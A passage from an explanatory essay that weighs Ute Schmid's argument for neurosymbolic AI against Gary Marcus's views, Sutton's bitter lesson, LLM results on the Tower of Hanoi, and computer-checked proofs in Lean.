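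The hybrid learned those rules from the demonstrations, using a method that Lorang, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting*. People label each transition and say which pictures show the same state, and a solver finds the simplest set of rules that fits. The method can work with as few as five demonstrations of a skill, but it assumes that the resulting map of states is complete and free of errors. The comparison is good evidence that explicit structure reduces the data needed. It supports Schmid's slogan less directly, because the system learned most of that structure instead of receiving it.

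The four-block result is also relevant to robustness, because neither system had trained on a puzzle of that size. Of the results here, it comes closest to measuring Schmid's claim about unfamiliar inputs. But a fourth block only makes the same puzzle longer, so the result is little evidence of how the systems would handle other changes, such as a camera in a new position or an object the detector has never seen.

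Adding correct knowledge does not always help. *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies* (2026) tested two ways of giving a neural classifier background knowledge. The first penalises the network during training when its answers contradict the knowledge, and the second builds the constraints into its output. Only the second reliably produced more consistent predictions than an ordinary network.

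None of these comparisons measures bias. Schmid's example of bias is Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned from past hiring data to reject women for IT jobs. A rule to ignore gender is easy to write, but it is only part of the solution because other details in an application can reveal the applicant's gender.

### The price of knowledge

Plattform Lernende Systeme acknowledges that coding knowledge by hand is expensive, that tacit knowledge is hard to represent, and that nobody can anticipate every case. It also notes that there are no guidelines for building hybrid systems and that these systems often do not transfer to other fields. For example, a hospital that pays for rules about bowel tumours may have to start again for skin tumours, whereas a neural method may need only new images.

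Labelled data can be expensive too. Hitzler, Shimizu and colleagues' report on the Dagstuhl seminar, *(Actual) Neurosymbolic AI*, puts the cost of labelling a medical image at up to $50. At that price, 10,000 images would cost $500,000, which would pay for a lot of work on rules. But the seminar's group on small data also concluded that adding knowledge always takes work of its own, because someone has to acquire it, represent it and make sure it is relevant.

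Cropper and colleagues point out that irrelevant knowledge can even make learning worse. In the Minimalist Machine, for example, each rule combines two concepts and has four slots. Each slot takes one of three variables, so there are 3⁴ = 81 ways to fill them. With ten known concepts, plus the one it is learning, the machine has 11² × 81 = 9,801 possible rules to consider. With 100 known concepts, it has 826,281. Every added concept enlarges the search, though a useful one can make up for this by shortening the solution.

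One way to handle mistaken knowledge is to let the training data correct it. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) describes a network whose initial weights encode background rules and can change during training. In some tests it trained faster than a comparable network without the rules. Such a network would have helped in the factory if it had trained on enough parts to correct the engineer's mistake. The approach is unsuitable for a safety limit, which is useful only if training cannot remove it.

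Knowledge also helps with some kinds of unfamiliar input but not others. Plattform Lernende Systeme lists coping badly with new and contradictory situations as a weakness of symbolic AI, and coping with situations far from the training data as a potential strength of hybrid AI. The Hanoi rule, learned from three examples, works for ten discs but does not cover a disc that is stuck. Schmid notes that a knowledge-based system for cars would not process a picture of a washing machine at all. That is safer than calling it a car, but the system still cannot handle the picture.

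Missing benchmarks make these questions harder to settle. According to the Dagstuhl group on benchmarks, two hybrid systems can get similar scores for different reasons, and current tests do not show how much the neural and symbolic parts each contributed. The small-data group adds that standard measures such as accuracy ignore how much training data a system used, which is what Schmid's claim is about.

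### Models that do not start from nothing

Developers often adapt a model already trained on a huge general dataset, using a few examples of their own. Plattform Lernende Systeme itself listed this kind of reuse among the advantages of data-driven AI in 2023. Schmid's 2024 statement that machine learning involves "learning everything from scratch over and over again" therefore no longer describes much of the field well.

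A pretrained model also avoids relearning what it already knows, but it got that knowledge from data. Whether it saves data depends on whether one counts the data used for pretraining. The Dagstuhl report says that large language models routinely train on more than a trillion tokens, or pieces of text. But a hospital with 200 labelled scans cares mainly about how many more it needs, and a pretrained model may reduce that number, as Schmid wants explicit knowledge to do.

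*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests that explicit knowledge can still help a model that is already pretrained. A pretrained model identifies a few relevant facts in images of a simulated household, and a symbolic planner works out the actions. The system completed 94.5% to 99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3% to 97.8% in another, depending on the model. Models that had to interpret the images and plan the actions on their own performed much worse, and a small model with the planner was more reliable than a much larger one without it.

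Neural robot models are improving too. In *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026), further training by trial and error raised a pretrained model's success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, from 48.9% to 99.0%, and on the long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. Such training can evidently fix weaknesses that might otherwise seem to require a symbolic planner. But it takes many attempts, so this result challenges the claim about robustness more than the claim about data.

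Schmid acknowledges that hybrid systems have not yet reduced the need for data as much as she hopes. The Dagstuhl report on cognition, which she co-wrote, says that current neurosymbolic approaches to visual puzzles still need large training sets. They also learn rules only about the kinds of objects in their training examples. People, by contrast, can redescribe a problem until the examples fit a common pattern, and often seem to know at once which features matter.

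In her Dagstuhl talk, Hitzler and colleagues report, she named five research problems:

1. learning general rules from a few examples
2. combining the learning of perception with the learning of complex rules
3. understanding how people pick out the aspects worth generalising
4. giving systems the ability to monitor their own output for errors
5. aligning human and machine learning so that the two can solve problems together

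By 2009, Igor2 had solved the first of these problems for the Tower of Hanoi, but only after people had encoded the pegs and discs as symbols. In the second and third problems, the machine has to do that encoding itself.

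## How does her case compare with Gary Marcus's, and how has it fared against recent AI?

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, is the best-known advocate of combining neural networks with symbolic AI, and Schmid openly draws on his work. In her 2024 chapter she recommends *Rebooting AI* (2019), which Marcus wrote with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. One of the questions she asked ChatGPT for her Vienna slides comes from the same book. The 2023 Plattform Lernende Systeme paper she contributed to bases its list of hybrid systems partly on an essay Marcus published in 2022.

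Schmid and Marcus agree on most of what is wrong with pure deep learning. But they want symbols for different reasons, and the AI of 2025 and 2026 has weakened his reasons more than hers.

### Marcus's argument

Marcus traces his argument to a 1998 experiment, which he described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, an interview for *Communications of the ACM*. He trained small networks to return the number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks could copy some even numbers that were not in their training data, but they failed systematically on odd ones. Even numbers in binary always end in 0, so the networks had never been trained to output a final 1. Given 111 (seven), such a network tends to return 110 (six).

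A person would probably have guessed the rule "copy every digit". But "copy every digit but the last, then write 0" fits the examples just as well, so the preference for the simpler rule must come from the person. Schmid similarly argues on her slides that a learner without any such preference, or inductive bias, could only memorise its examples.

Marcus concluded that neural networks are good at interpolating between familiar examples but bad at extrapolating beyond them. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he expanded this into ten problems. The software entrepreneur Golo Roden, in *Is symbolic AI more relevant than ever?*, gives most weight to the lack of compositionality. This is the ability to combine known parts reliably into new wholes, as people do when they understand a sentence they have never heard. Two of the other problems resemble Schmid's criticisms: the networks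 are not transparent enough, and researchers have not integrated them well with prior knowledge. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several.

Marcus's 2022 essay, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, predicted that making networks larger would bring diminishing returns and would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever human minds can. When he spoke to Hoffmann, soon after AlphaFold's developers won a Nobel Prize in 2024, he thought events had proved him right because the big companies' training runs were falling short of expectations.

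### What the symbols are for

Marcus borrows the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation, and compares LLMs to the first and classical AI to the second, whereas Schmid distinguishes knowledge people can put into words from knowledge they can't. If a neural network could deliberate reliably, Marcus would lose his main reason for adding symbols, but Schmid would keep hers, because people still couldn't read the network's reasoning.

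Schmid and Marcus also measure success differently. In 2014 Marcus proposed a comprehension challenge, in which an AI system watches a new film and answers questions about why the characters acted as they did or why a line is funny. The system can pass without anyone understanding how it works. Schmid's standard comes from the AI pioneer Donald Michie, who distinguished three levels of machine learning in 1988. In weak learning, a program's predictions improve with more data. In strong learning, it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. In ultra-strong learning, it teaches this to people, who then perform better than if they had only studied the data. The three-move rule in the Island Game failed by this last standard.

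Marcus puts more emphasis on reliable reasoning and Schmid on human understanding and control, but their aims overlap. The subtitle of *Rebooting AI* is *Building Artificial Intelligence We Can Trust*, and Marcus complained to Hoffmann that nobody can tell an LLM not to discriminate by race or sex and rely on it to comply. Schmid also wants robust models that need less data. Their priorities differ when these aims conflict. Where training data are scarce, Schmid is willing to start with a model that performs poorly and let experts improve it through their corrections. Marcus sees an unreliable model as the problem, and he would probably be happier than Schmid with a reliable one that nobody understood.

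Schmid and Marcus have little in common on general intelligence. Marcus thinks AGI is possible but that the industry is pursuing it the wrong way. He told Hoffmann that even hybrids would be only a partial solution, because they would still be unable to observe something and build a structured model of how it works. Schmid states in her slides, without argument, that general AI requires consciousness and intentionality. This makes it almost impossible to test whether a system has general intelligence, since no performance on any task would be enough. The rest of her case doesn't depend on this claim.

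Marcus is also much more combative than Schmid. He speaks of "boneheaded mistakes" and says investors have left "no oxygen" for other approaches. Schmid lists opportunities, such as relief from repetitive work, alongside problems such as invented facts and energy use. In bidt's *Communicator Award 2026*, a piece about a prize she won for science communication, she says a basic understanding of AI's potential and limits is essential for democratic debate.

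### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), made the best-known case against this approach in his short 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He describes the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own understanding of a field into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes the program. In speech recognition, for instance, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. If Sutton is right, following Schmid's slogan about not relearning what we already know is tempting but mistaken, because the knowledge that saves work now will hold the program back later.

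Sutton's general methods are learning and search, so both sides can claim AlphaGo. Plattform Lernende Systeme counts it as a hybrid because it searches a tree of moves, while Sutton counts that search among the general methods that win. AlphaGo learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned only by playing against itself, and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Two years later, DeepMind's MuZero searched without being given the rules, using a model of the game it had learned itself, with no loss of strength. DeepMind had removed the human knowledge in stages but kept the tree search throughout. This bears out Sutton's view of human knowledge, though the hybrid camp can still fairly cite the search in support of its own.

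AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a weaker example of a hybrid. Marcus calls AlphaFold neurosymbolic, and Plattform Lernende Systeme points to its symbolic representation of a molecule's three-dimensional structure. AlphaFold 2's designers built in knowledge, including the geometry of protein chains. But the program draws no logical inferences and contains no rules a biologist could read, so it is a hybrid only in the wide sense. Its successor, AlphaFold 3 (2024), dropped some of the built-in geometry, as Sutton would have expected.

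Luc De Raedt, a leading researcher on neurosymbolic AI, comes close to recommending what Sutton warns against. In AIhub's *Interview with Luc De Raedt* (2025), he accepts that hybrids risk losing both the efficiency of neural networks and the rigour of logic, and suggests building specific solutions for specific cases. Building such solutions has a poor record as a strategy for the whole field over several decades. But a hospital with 200 labelled scans needs a system for this year's patients and can't wait ten years for a better method.

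### Claims that dated quickly

Defenders of scaling can also point out that some of Schmid's examples quickly went out of date. In January 2023 she asked ChatGPT how many passengers are on a bus if five people get on and eight get off. Nobody can answer that without knowing how many were on it before. ChatGPT subtracted eight from five, got minus three, and then concluded that there were two. Schmid comments on her slide that ChatGPT "has no world knowledge and no mathematical knowledge". Next to this comment she notes that ChatGPT gave a correct answer in English on 6 June.

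She was candid in recording the correction, but she did not change her general verdict. In her 2025 chapter she writes that there is still no established method for evaluating generative AI, so anecdotes dominate. The bus puzzle is one such anecdote. She also describes a more systematic test, by Herbold and colleagues in 2023, in which teachers graded essays without knowing who had written them. On average, they rated essays from GPT-3.5 below those of school pupils, but essays from its successor, GPT-4, above them.

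Other German researchers later made similar judgements. *Sind Sprachmodelle ein Weg zu genereller künstlicher Intelligenz?* (2025) ("Are language models a path to general artificial intelligence?") is the transcript of a Science Media Center Germany press briefing held a week after the release of GPT-5. Holger Hoos of RWTH Aachen University said at the briefing that such systems were still very bad at logical inference compared with people. Michael Franke of the University of Tübingen described a small language model that had learned chess from records of games. He said a human player can learn how an invented new piece moves from two or three examples, but a language model would almost have to be retrained from scratch. That may be true of the small model. A large language model can read a description of the new piece in its prompt and apply it without retraining, although it may not play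 well.

At the same briefing, Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart warned against making too much of the disappointment over GPT-5. He said machine intelligence had clearly kept improving over the previous three or four years. That trend continued over the following year.

A more durable claim in Schmid's 2025 chapter is that people generalise more robustly and flexibly than machines in everyday matters, and from less data. She cites *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote. The part about data is the safest, since children learn to talk from far fewer than a trillion words.

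### The Tower of Hanoi, again

In June 2025 the Tower of Hanoi, which Schmid had used for Igor2, became part of the argument over whether language models can reason. *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, used it and three other puzzles that could be made gradually harder to compare ordinary LLMs with reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. Ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest versions, and reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain size, about ten discs in the Tower of Hanoi, both kinds failed completely. Close to that point, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

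Marcus thought this confirmed what he had been arguing since 1998, and pointed out that symbolic programs had solved the puzzle in the 1950s. He admitted that many people also fail with eight discs, but thought a machine should do better.

Alex Lawsen replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with help from the AI model Claude and later described as a joke that had got out of hand. Some of its objections were still sound. A few of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple test had no solution, and the researchers had counted the models' answers as failures. Some of the Tower of Hanoi solutions were too long for the models to write out. When Lawsen asked models for a program to print the moves, rather than the moves themselves, they could handle fifteen discs.

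The length limit explains only some of the failures. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, which at about ten tokens a move is over 300,000 tokens, and the models had a limit of 64,000. But ten discs take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, well within the limit.

A better explanation is that small errors add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 1,023 moves in a row only about 36% of the time. At 99%, it will almost never finish. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy. The researchers split the twenty-disc puzzle into its 1,048,575 single moves, had a small LLM propose each move several times, and accepted a proposal once it led the others by enough votes. The system made no mistakes, but the researchers had told the LLM how to choose the next move, and an ordinary program counted the votes.

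So LLMs can state the rule and write a program that carries it out, but they are unreliable at writing out long solutions move by move without outside support. In practice, few people need them to work without that support. The result is also weak evidence about whether LLMs can discover solutions, because the program for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks and a model can recall it.

### Proofs that a symbolic program checks

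Recall cannot explain AI's mathematical results in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), with a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians had proved the theorem in the 1990s, but dozens of AI agents working under one researcher put the whole proof into checkable form in 11 days.

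Statements in Lean are precise enough for a small program, the kernel, to check each step of a proof against a few fixed rules of inference. The kernel rejects any step that does not follow, however convincing it sounds. This is symbolic AI in the plainest sense, so neural networks wrote the proofs and a symbolic program checked them.

Both camps can claim this success. Marcus has long wanted to combine pattern recognition with formal reasoning, and here formal checking makes the result certain. A defender of scaling can reply that nobody built a theory of waves into the network. OpenAI's models also found their proof on 18 October, a day before it was in Lean, so Lean confirmed the proof but did not discover it. The scaling side has the stronger argument about discovery. Marcus told Hoffmann that generative AI does not work for the kind of formal reasoning chess requires, yet a new proof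 in analysis requires much more.

The proofs also weaken part of a 2023 claim by Plattform Lernende Systeme that further scaling cannot solve the fundamental problems of large models. It gave explainability and logical or mathematical ability as examples. Larger models with better training have since overcome much of the mathematical weakness, but their size has not made them explainable.

Lean does not solve that problem either. A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but not how the model arrived at the proof or why it tried one route rather than another. Lean's kernel checks only the proof itself, so it would accept the same text from a person or from a program that generated it at random.

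The kernel applies the same rules to every proof and contains nothing about waves or prime numbers, so it is also not the sort of background knowledge Schmid wants to build in. The libraries of theorems that people have already added to Lean are closer to her idea, because users can build on earlier results without proving them again.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean matches the conjecture they care about, because the kernel cannot. Once they have, they have to take very little about the mathematics on trust. Medicine has no equivalent of the kernel, so Schmid's argument for readable reasons still holds there.

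### Does a language model with tools count as a hybrid?

Lean is one of many symbolic tools that LLMs now use, along with calculators, databases and programs that run code. Marcus's July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* counts models that run code as neurosymbolic. Andreas Hotho, a professor of data science in Würzburg, takes a similar view in a 2026 interview with Müller, in *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle*. He says that for a long time AI systems could not move smoothly between strict rules and uncertain judgements as people do, but that language models now can, which makes rules useful again. He thinks LLMs are very unlikely to replace symbolic reasoning completely, since they still lose track when a problem involves too many relationships.

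De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, set a much stricter condition. In their definition, a logical formula and a neural network's degrees of belief have to meet in a single calculation. For a finite number of possible situations ω, it is:

*F*(φ) = Σ *l*(φ, ω) · *b*(φ, ω)

Here φ is the formula. The function *l* selects the situations in which the formula holds, and *b* is the weight that the network gives to each situation. Their example is the rule that people in a mathematics department are happy only if they have coffee or a publication. Suppose a network processes a camera image and assigns probabilities of 0.9 to happiness, 0.6 to coffee and 0.2 to a publication. Only one of the eight possible situations breaks the rule, the one in which somebody is happy with neither coffee nor a publication. If the three are independent, its probability is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 =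 0.288. The other seven add up to 0.712, so the system computes a 71.2% probability that the rule is true.

DeepProbLog, which Schmid cites in 2025 as an example of hybrid AI, works this way, combining a network that recognises handwritten digits with rules of arithmetic. An LLM that uses Lean does not fit the definition unless the definition is stretched, because the LLM produces a finished text, which Lean accepts or rejects without using the network's degrees of belief.

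If neural models that use symbolic tools count as hybrid AI, then hybrid AI has succeeded, though hardly in the way its advocates had planned. Developers trained general models to use general symbolic software, without experts having to build their knowledge into each system. Under a narrower definition that excludes tool use, most recent progress has come from purely neural models, and the tightly integrated systems De Raedt prefers have contributed little.

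The label matters less to Schmid than to Marcus, because her concern is whether people can judge and correct what a system produces. Her recent public work emphasizes this concern even more. bidt's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Bildung* ("Artificial Intelligence and Education") announced a lecture she gave on 28 October 2026, which extends her worry about lost expertise to skills that people never acquire because they leave the thinking to AI.

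Better models increase this danger, because people have more reason to delegate to a system that is usually right. But adding symbolic rules alone does little to reduce it. A tutoring program doesn't need logical rules to withhold its answer until the pupil has tried the problem, and a pupil can copy a readable explanation without thinking about it.
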